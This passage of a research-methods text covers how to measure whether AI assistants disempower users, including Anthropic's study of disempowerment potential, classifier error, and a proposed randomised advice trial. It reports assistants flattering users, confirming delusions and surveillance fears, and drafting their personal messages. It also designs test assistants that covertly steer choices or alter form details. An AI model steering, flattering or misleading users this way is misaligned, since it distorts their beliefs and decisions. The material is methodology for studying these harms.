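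Under this definition, losing a skill or deferring to someone counts as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or misaligned actions. This avoids treating reliance itself as a loss, but whether a user has been disempowered then depends almost entirely on their values, which are rarely clear from a conversation.

For this reason the researchers mainly rate disempowerment *potential*, meaning how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes his understanding of his illness. The potential is there even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

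### How the study rated conversations

The analysis had three main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as requests to debug code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations remained, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three types of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred.
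3. The model summarised what happened in the conversations, a program grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read these descriptions instead of the conversations.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives approximate rates for every level.

| Type of potential | What a severe rating requires | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
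|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions to the assistant, across several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

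Action distortion potential is the most common type at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. This may be because the scale's wording ties severe ratings to several areas of life, and few people discuss several in one conversation. A woman who lets the assistant make just one decision, whether to leave her husband, might get only a moderate rating.

The rates also depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and wellness and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate in the advice trial, where everyone would discuss a personal decision.

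In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote users' romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. In another, it told users they were right to suspect that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. Potential reality distortion came most often from flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright fabrication. Users usually asked for these messages and judgements and seldom objected to them.

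Conversations rated higher on the amplifying factors were generally rated higher on disempowerment potential too. But the same model rated both from the same text, and the definitions overlap, so part of the association may come from counting the same sentences twice. For example, "You know better than me" is a sign of treating the AI as an authority, and it may also suggest that the user is leaving moral judgement to the AI.

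### How accurate the ratings are

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with a person's on a small sample. One labeller rated 50 English-language conversations on the three types of potential and the four amplifying factors, 350 ratings in all. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the labeller's exactly in 74.3% of cases and were within one severity level in 96.3%.

Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe conversations, which are the ones the headline figures count. One-level errors can also distort those figures. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so if the model rated one in twenty truly moderate conversations as severe, these would make up about a quarter of the severe total.

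When only one person labels the messages, nobody can tell whether that person's remaining disagreements with the model are the model's mistakes or questions people would also disagree on. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a more informative check, in which researchers labelled 560 messages and measured agreement using kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model agreed with the researchers at 0.566, and they agreed with one another at 0.613, so the model did nearly as well as another person would have.

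Sharma and colleagues also tested the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe potential or amplifying factors. But Opus 4.5, rather than a person, classified the conversations used as the standard, so the test would not reveal any kind of steering that both models miss.

### The base-rate problem

When something is very rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 760 in a million conversations are truly severe. A classifier detects 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the rest (its specificity):

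correct detections = 0.90 × 760 = 684

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,240 ≈ 999

Only 41% of the flagged conversations are severe, and a researcher who simply counted flags would report a rate of 0.168% instead of 0.076%.

The error rates in this example are invented, and they can't match the study's. Its models rated only about 760 conversations per million as severe for reality distortion, fewer than the 999 false alarms in the example. The screen greatly reduces false alarms, because only about 73,500 conversations per million reach Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated one in 1,000 of those as severe, about 73 of the 760 severe ratings would be wrong. If it wrongly rated one in 100 as severe, about 730 would be.

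A check on 50 conversations can't tell these two cases apart. Even if none of the 50 were truly severe, a model with the higher error rate would have about a 60% chance of raising no false alarm. To measure how often the model's severe ratings are wrong, people would need to read a few hundred randomly chosen conversations that it had rated severe. They would also need to read a sample of the others to estimate how many severe cases it had missed.

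Some of the flagged conversations were false alarms. One amplifying factor was meant to identify users who treated the AI as a master or guru, but in the second most common pattern among the conversations it flagged, users made the AI call *them* "Master". False alarms also affected a much more common category in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model sorted conversations by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. It found 78% of the "expressing" conversations, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled "expressing" belonged in that category.

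Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise estimates. Comparisons within the study are somewhat more reliable, since false alarms alone are unlikely to explain why the rate is many times higher in relationship conversations than in software conversations. But the model may make more mistakes on emotional topics than on code.

### Evidence of actual distortion

The model found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%). It found no cases of actual value judgement distortion. The narrow intervals account only for chance variation in which conversations the researchers sampled, not for errors by the model. The researchers had tested the model on only a few positive examples for these categories.

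The figures for beliefs and actions rest on different kinds of evidence. To count as a case of reality distortion, a user had to show that the conversation had led her to a false belief, for example by saying she was now convinced or by acting on it. Most such users expressed continued belief and no regret, which fits the evidence that people often don't notice what has influenced them. A researcher who waits for complaints will therefore miss most of these cases. In one group of about 50, people who had come to believe in conspiracies went on to end relationships or prepare public announcements.

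A conversation counted as action distortion only if the user acted on the AI's influence and then either expressed regret or recognised that the action was not really hers. Some users, for example, wrote "it wasn't me" after sending a message the assistant had drafted. The nurse would not count, because she never found out about the wrong date. Someone who freely chose to send a message and was sorry only because it went badly might count, since one of the instructions' qualifying examples is a user who sent a drafted message and damaged a relationship. The instructions exclude informed choices that turn out badly, but a model can't easily tell from one unhappy remark whether the user regrets such a choice or an action that was not really hers.

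Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to the chat to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms inflate the figures, and nobody has measured how many false alarms there are.

### Approval and autonomy

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three types of disempowerment.

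A company that used satisfaction to measure autonomy would therefore have counted these conversations as better than average. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion also had more positive ratings than average, even though they had apparently left people believing something false. Conversations with actual action distortion had fewer positive ratings than average, but this is partly a result of the definition, because people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to praise it.

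The researchers also suggest that approval may be high because people have a robust desire to defer. Someone who is tired of weighing up a decision may want a clear answer, get one, and be pleased for good reasons. If so, the ratings of disempowerment potential are a bad measure of autonomy, because they partly record willing delegation, which need not be a loss of autonomy. Thumbs-up ratings can't show whether this reading is right or whether satisfaction is the bad measure instead. It would help to return to the same users a month later, show them what the assistant had omitted, and ask whether they were still glad to have left the decision to it.

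Timing could also account for some of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. This can explain at most 3.9 percentage points of the gap, the difference between the best month and the average. Comparing conversations within each month would remove the effect of timing.

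The people who give ratings are also unusual, and their habits may change. As models improve, fewer users may press thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. The researchers mention this as one possible reason for the rise in disempowerment potential. But the rise also appeared within high-risk topics, so a changing mix of topics can't fully explain it.

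High approval does not prove that training on user feedback makes assistants more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are expected to like them. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scored replies did not much change the share that were disempowering, which suggests that the model neither strongly rewarded such replies nor discouraged them.

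### What is missing from a record

The most serious gap in conversation records is information about the user's own values. If a woman asks, "Am I wrong to want to leave him?" and the assistant says no, a reader can see that she asked for a moral verdict and got one, but not whether she had reached the same verdict a year ago. The man in the previous section who let an assistant manage his pension had first compared several assistants and set limits. If he did this outside the recorded conversation, the record would look like that of someone who had given up deciding.

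Facts about private life are nearly as hard to judge. The model's instructions include an example of severe distortion potential in which an assistant supports a user's suspicion that her husband is poisoning her and urges her to leave without checking. The assistant is plainly overconfident, but this is *actual* distortion only if the belief is false, and the model has only the user's account. If the husband is dangerous, the conversation may have improved her understanding of her situation.

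The study also rated each conversation separately. Suppose an assistant mentions hospital administration once in each of 20 conversations with the nurse. A rater who sees only one of these conversations would find a harmless suggestion, although the 20 together may have changed her career. Linking records by user would help, but it would intrude more on privacy.

Even linked records omit what happens outside the chat. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. In 22% of cases, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, relatives or professionals. The rest may have had such support without mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, whom people would have asked instead,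 or what they did afterwards. They suggest interviewing people later.

It is hard to say whether 8% is high without a comparison. Friends also call one another's partners toxic after hearing one side of the story, and people on internet forums tell strangers to leave their marriages. If people would otherwise have gone to a worse adviser, an assistant with substantial disempowerment potential might still leave them better off. The advice trial could provide the comparison through random assignment, but disempowerment potential could not be its main outcome, because people in the search group have no conversation to rate, and rating them all "none" would guarantee that the assistant looked worse.

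### Testing the assistant instead of the user

Researchers can instead give AI models standard requests and score their replies. OpenAI combines such tests with its estimates of how often sensitive conversations occur in ChatGPT, because these conversations are so rare that it does not want to rely on usage data alone. Researchers can fill a test with difficult cases, so the base-rate problem mostly disappears. They can also send every model the same requests, whereas in real use the requests differ because different products attract different people.

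*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to human agency, defined as the capacity to shape one's future willfully by taking action. One model, GPT-4.1, wrote and filtered the requests, producing 500 for each of six behaviours. Another, o3, scored the replies of 25 models by deducting points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
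|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
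| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, for example, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current products, but the pattern across behaviours is more lasting evidence about measurement. Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%) and worst at respecting unusual values (25.1%). xAI's models scored 17.8% and 52.0% on the same two behaviours. Which company supports agency better therefore depends on how the behaviours are weighted, and Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard.

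People also disagree about what supports agency. The researchers had 468 online workers judge 900 of the replies, with about five workers judging each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.583 for agreement with the workers' average judgement, while individual workers scored only 0.320 for agreement with the average of the others. o3 evidently predicts the group's opinion better than a typical worker does, but the group may be wrong about what helps users.

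No score in the benchmark measures an effect on a person. The simulated users have no values to distort and cannot act on the replies, and each test ends after a single answer. On the test about important decisions, models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something, which lowered their scores. A real user might have weighed that recommendation and rejected it. If the model had refused to recommend anything, she might have thought harder about what she wanted, or asked another chatbot. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the effects of such behaviours, for example in schools, to test whether an assistant that encourages learning helps students learn more.

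## Combining measures in one study

No single measure covers user autonomy, so a trial of an AI assistant needs several. Glawe and colleagues recommend combining autonomy questionnaires with measures of the sense of agency, and following people for longer in ordinary settings. Researchers who combine measures must then decide how to interpret both agreement and disagreement between them.

### Why two questionnaires can agree and both mislead

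Suppose assistant users score higher than web searchers on a questionnaire about felt autonomy and also on one about control. These may not be two independent findings, because the same people answered both questionnaires in one sitting. A good mood, a liking for the product or a habit of agreeing could have raised both scores. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for variation that comes from how an attribute is measured rather than from the attribute itself.

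*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2023) averaged seven analyses of published data. The attribute being measured accounted for 41% of the variation in people's answers, the measurement method for 24% and random error for 33%. With these shares, answers to two items would correlate at 0.24 even if the items measured unrelated attributes, provided the method affected both in the same way.

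Correlations between two attributes were also 1.6 to 2.5 times as strong, on average, when one person rated both as when different people did. Some of this gap may reflect the second rater's limited knowledge rather than bias from using one rater, because a manager knows less about a worker's satisfaction than the worker does. Some researchers think the whole problem of single-rater bias is exaggerated. Separating the questionnaires in time made less difference. Correlations from a single occasion were 0.9 to 1.4 times as strong as those from separate occasions, so asking about autonomy on Monday and control on Friday would not make the answers independent.

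Random assignment balances the groups for people who habitually agree with questionnaire items, but not for enthusiasm about the assistant. If scores on two questionnaires rise together in the assistant group, both may be measuring how much people like the assistant.

### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They showed why with 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general opinion of each child more than courtesy.

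For autonomy, suppose 400 people use an assistant to plan a change of career. The researcher measures two attributes in two ways:

- felt autonomy by questionnaire, with items such as "My decision reflects what I really want"
- felt autonomy by behaviour, as the time people spend on the plan once nobody is paying them
- actual control by questionnaire, with items such as "If I had asked for something different, the plan would have been different"
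- actual control by behaviour, as the share of requested changes that appear in the finished plan

The invented results are below, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Felt autonomy, questionnaire | Actual control, questionnaire | Felt autonomy, behaviour | Actual control, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Actual control, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
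| Felt autonomy, behaviour | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.60) | |
| Actual control, behaviour | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

Convergence between questionnaire and behaviour is 0.25 for felt autonomy and 0.30 for actual control. Both figures are above zero, but modest.

To judge discrimination, the researcher compares these figures with the rest of the table. They should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither attribute nor method, which are 0.10 and 0.20, and they do, though with 400 people the gap between 0.25 and 0.20 could easily be chance. They should also exceed the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method. The correlation between the two behavioural measures is low enough, at 0.15, but the correlation between the two questionnaires is far too high, at 0.60. A researcher who had used only the questionnaires might have presented that 0.60 as proof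 that they work. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the attributes are related in the same pattern under every method, but this requires at least three attributes.

The failure remains after correcting for measurement noise. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities raises the convergence for felt autonomy to 0.35, but it also raises the correlation between the questionnaires to 0.73. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend estimating such corrected correlations from several items per measure and comparing them with formal tests. More complex models that separate the effects of the attribute from those of the method often fail to produce a usable solution.

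Behavioural measures can share method variance too. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study of rats in which hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as strongly as each measure correlated with itself on retesting. Two measures from the same chat log might both reflect how much a person types.

Weak correlations between questionnaires and behavioural tasks are also normal. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for attributes such as self-control, empathy and risk preference. Many behavioural tasks are unreliable, and they often measure the best people can do in an unusual situation, whereas questionnaires ask what they usually do. A low correlation therefore doesn't show whether either measure is wrong, or which one. To find out, researchers have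 to change the attribute and see which measures change with it.

### A validation experiment with known influences

Before studying a real product, researchers can test their measures on assistants built to influence users in known ways. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* similarly tested its scales on partners of different quality, but a more cooperative partner is presumably also more pleasant, so differences in scores might reflect pleasantness. A stricter test includes an assistant that is more pleasant but does not affect autonomy.

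The decision should be real but harmless. Suppose participants choose one of six evening courses, and the researcher pays the fee. Everyone first divides 100 points among priorities such as enjoyment, career value and meeting people. They then talk to one of six assistants, all based on the same model:

1. The plain assistant describes the courses and answers questions.
2. The steering assistant covertly promotes one course, which a computer draws at random for each participant. It mentions that course first and leaves out its drawbacks.
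3. The questioning assistant asks what matters to the user and relates each course to the answer.
4. The polished assistant writes better and plans the journey to class, but gives the same information about the courses as the plain one.
5. The slider assistant has controls labelled with the user's priorities, which do nothing.
6. The altering assistant fills in the enrolment form but changes one of four details the user specified, such as the start date. The researcher corrects the form before sending it.

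The study needs the last assistant because it is the only one that changes how much control participants actually have. Even a participant who is steered gets the course she chooses. The table shows how results on valid measures should compare with those for the plain assistant.

| Assistant | Felt autonomy (questionnaire) | Felt control (rating) | Details carried out (record) | Fit with initial priorities |
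|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | No change unless users notice | No change unless users notice | No change | Falls |
| Questioning | Rises | May rise | No change | Rises |
| Polished | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Slider | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Altering | No change unless users notice | Falls if users notice | Falls | No change |

If felt autonomy rises with the polished assistant, the questionnaire is partly measuring product quality. Almost any assistant that people like would then score well, so the researcher should rewrite the questionnaire before the main trial. If felt control rises with the sliders, the rating reflects the appearance of control.

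If felt autonomy does not rise with the questioning assistant, the items may be insensitive, or being asked about one's values may not make people feel freer. An assistant that openly presses for one course would help separate these explanations, because an autonomy questionnaire whose scores do not change under open pressure is of little use. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a precedent for the questioning assistant, randomly assigned 3,793 adults to four groups, one of which saw AI advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decisions.

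If fit does not fall with the steering assistant, the researcher should check whether the steering worked. By chance, one participant in six (17%) would choose the course the computer drew. If 40% choose it but fit stays the same, the measure of fit has failed. If only 17% choose it, the steering has failed and the experiment does not test the measure.

If steered participants feel as free as anyone else, the questionnaire has not failed, because it measures their experience and not the steering.

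Half of these predictions are that nothing will change, and a statistically non-significant difference does not confirm them. The researcher should decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, then show that the true difference is smaller. To show that it is within 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, she needs about 430 people per group, or 2,580 in total. That is a large experiment, but without it she would be testing her instruments and the product at the same time.

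### The advice trial in full

Participants are adults who still have a personal decision to make. The researcher excludes anyone in immediate danger, such as a person who wants to leave a violent partner, and randomly assigns everyone else to the AI assistant or the search engine. She gives a random half of each group a pretest, as in a Solomon design.

| When | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Everyone describes the decision. The pretest half also rates felt autonomy, lists options, weights priorities, and says whether they would turn to an AI or a person for their next decision |
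| Days 1 to 28 | Everyone uses the assigned tool for the decision, as often as they like |
| Day 28 | Everyone names their decision, or the option they favour if undecided, then rates felt autonomy, the statement "I decided what to do", and the vignettes about imaginary people |
| Days 29 to 35 | Everyone goes without both tools, then lists options and reasons for a new dilemma |
| Days 36 to 120 | Everyone may use either tool, without payment |
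| Day 120 | Everyone reports what they did, with records where possible, and repeats the ratings. Assistant users also see options the assistant left out, and searchers see options they had not found. Both groups say whether they stand by their decision |
| End | Everyone says what they think the study was about. The researcher then explains it and asks for permission to read their conversations or searches |

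The felt autonomy scale should have at least four items that name the decision, some of them reverse-worded. Intentional binding and switch rates are unsuitable for this kind of decision.

The question about whom people would turn to next has a precedent in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial that asked people before and after whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. A shift towards AI could mean that people have good reason to trust it or that they have lost the habit of asking friends, so the researcher should interpret it alongside the results of the week without tools.

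Researchers can ask participants for their conversations only at the end of the study, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did because people might chat differently if they knew somebody would read their messages. However, the two groups may refuse to share their conversations at different rates, so outcomes that depend on these should be secondary.

The researcher also needs to check that each group in the trial received what was intended. Luettgau and colleagues used an AI grader to confirm that 98.5% of conversations kept to the assigned type of topic and that the advice groups received more advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people. The model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they changed its instructions.

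Safety measures can change what a trial tests. Luettgau and colleagues had a program screen every reply and regenerate any it flagged as harmful. They estimate that 22 of their 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. A trial about leaving a job or a partner should do the same, but its results will then apply to an assistant with a filter that the commercial product may lack.

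The analysis plan, which the researcher publishes before recruiting anyone, has these parts:

- There are two primary outcomes, felt autonomy on day 28 among people without a pretest, and the fit between decisions and initial priorities among people with one. People who know the jobs or treatments in question rate the options without knowing who used which tool.
- Each primary outcome has a significance threshold of 2.5%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%.
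- Everyone stays in the group the researcher assigned them to, whatever they used.
- Before comparing ratings of felt autonomy, she tests the items for measurement invariance and compares how the groups rated the vignettes.
- Secondary outcomes are felt control, the options and reasons people list alone, later use of the tools, and, from the logs, how many of their instructions the assistant carried out.
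- There is no overall autonomy score, because a rise in felt autonomy could cancel out a fall in fit.

If the budget allows, a third group should use a version of the assistant that first asks users about their values. The assistant and the search engine differ in speed, format and the "AI" label, so a difference in results between their groups has many possible causes. Comparing two assistants that differ only in what they ask would narrow these down.

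### How many people the trial needs

Random error in a questionnaire does not change the expected difference between two groups, but it spreads the scores out, so the difference looks smaller beside that spread. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) derives the size of this effect for randomly assigned groups. If *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation:

observed *d* = true *d* × √reliability

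Here "true *d*" uses the standard deviation of people's real levels of the attribute. With 2.24 for the 2.5% threshold and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection, the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² / (observed *d*)² ≈ 19 / (observed *d*)²

Suppose the smallest effect worth detecting is a true *d* of 0.20.

| Reliability | Observed *d* | People per group |
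|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 475 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 530 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 680 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 950 |

A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a short autonomy scale. If 15% of people drop out over the month, the researcher must recruit 800 to end with 680. Each primary outcome uses half of the participants, so the trial needs four sets of 800, or 3,200 people, not the 2,000 in the original example.

Two further problems could increase the number of people the trial needs. The search group has no assistant to think about when answering, so the items may be less reliable in that group. With a reliability of 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the formula gives the same result as a reliability of about 0.62 in both, and the trial needs 770 people per group after dropout instead of 680. The usual reliability figure can also be too high, because it counts consistent method variance as if it were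 variance in autonomy. If a scale has a reliability of 0.8 but only 55% of its variance comes from autonomy, the observed effect is 74% of the true one, rather than the 89% implied by the reliability figure.

People in the search group may use an AI assistant anyway. If a fifth of them do and it has its full effect on them, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth, and the researcher needs to recruit about 1,250 people for each of the four sets. She could recruit only people who don't normally use assistants, but then the results might not apply to people who do.

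### When the measures disagree

Some results will probably conflict, and each conflict will have several possible explanations. The researcher should write down in advance which explanations she would consider and how she would test them, because afterwards it is easy to choose the one she likes best.

| Result in the assistant group | Rival explanations | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
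| Felt autonomy up, decisions fit initial priorities less well | People learned something and changed their priorities; the assistant steered them unnoticed; they now apply a more lenient standard | Randomly vary which considerations the assistant raises first; show people what it left out; compare vignette ratings |
| Felt control down, better at telling good advice from bad | The assistant admits uncertainty, which makes people careful; checking is tiring; people blame themselves for poor outcomes | Vary stated uncertainty and the effort of checking separately; ask about control before the outcome |
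| Felt autonomy up, fewer options listed when alone | People delegate willingly; they have lost a skill; they can't be bothered | Pay some people for good lists; repeat the task after a longer period without the tool |
| Felt autonomy down, more instructions carried out | Confirming every step is a burden; people have become alert to pressure; the pretest made them stricter | Remove routine confirmations but keep the power to refuse; compare people with and without a pretest |
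| Felt autonomy unchanged, decisions cluster on a few options | The assistant steers people unnoticed; those options are better; the search group missed them | Vary the order and selection of options; have independent experts rate them |
| Every questionnaire up, no behaviour changed | People like the product; only their experience has changed; the behavioural measures are too noisy | Compare with the polished assistant; check the reliability of the behavioural measures |

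In the first row's result, for example, many assistant users might begin by valuing free evenings and end by valuing job security. The researcher could run a further experiment in which the assistant gives everyone the same facts but raises security first with a random half of users and free evenings first with the rest. If people's priorities follow whichever came first, the order influenced them, since both halves had the same facts. If both halves move equally towards security, they may have learned something, but an argument that misled both halves would produce the same pattern. Showing people the opposing case would test whether they had been misled.

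She should also check whether the same people report high felt autonomy and show poor fit. The average rise in felt autonomy and the average fall in fit might come from different participants, if the assistant made some freer and steered others. Everyone in the pretest half has both scores, so she can calculate what share of each group has this combination. If it is 30% of assistant users and 18% of searchers, the assistant has probably produced the combination. If the shares are equal, the two averages describe different people and need separate explanations.

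To test for the result in the second row, the researcher would need an extra task with known answers, such as questions about employment law, because the trial itself cannot measure how well people tell good advice from bad. Feeling less in control while judging better is not necessarily a loss, because someone who learns that an assistant is sometimes wrong may rightly feel less sure of the outcome. But if someone feels less in control because the assistant makes her check 20 trivial details, the designers can remove that burden without affecting her judgement.

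### Judging someone else's claim

A company might announce that its assistant "increases user autonomy by 12%", or a critic that chatbots are destroying it. A reader can ask the same questions of both:

- Which component did the study measure, and does the headline describe the same one?
- What did the comparison group use, and did the researchers assign people at random?
- Would the score also have risen if the product had merely been more pleasant or more successful?
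- Did any of the evidence come from something other than users' own answers?
- Have the researchers shown that the measure responds to a known influence and ignores irrelevant ones?
- Could using the product, or answering earlier questions, have changed how people understood the items?
- If the study reports no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
- How long did it follow people, and what could they do without the product?
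- Did the researchers publish their main outcomes in advance, and do they report all of them?
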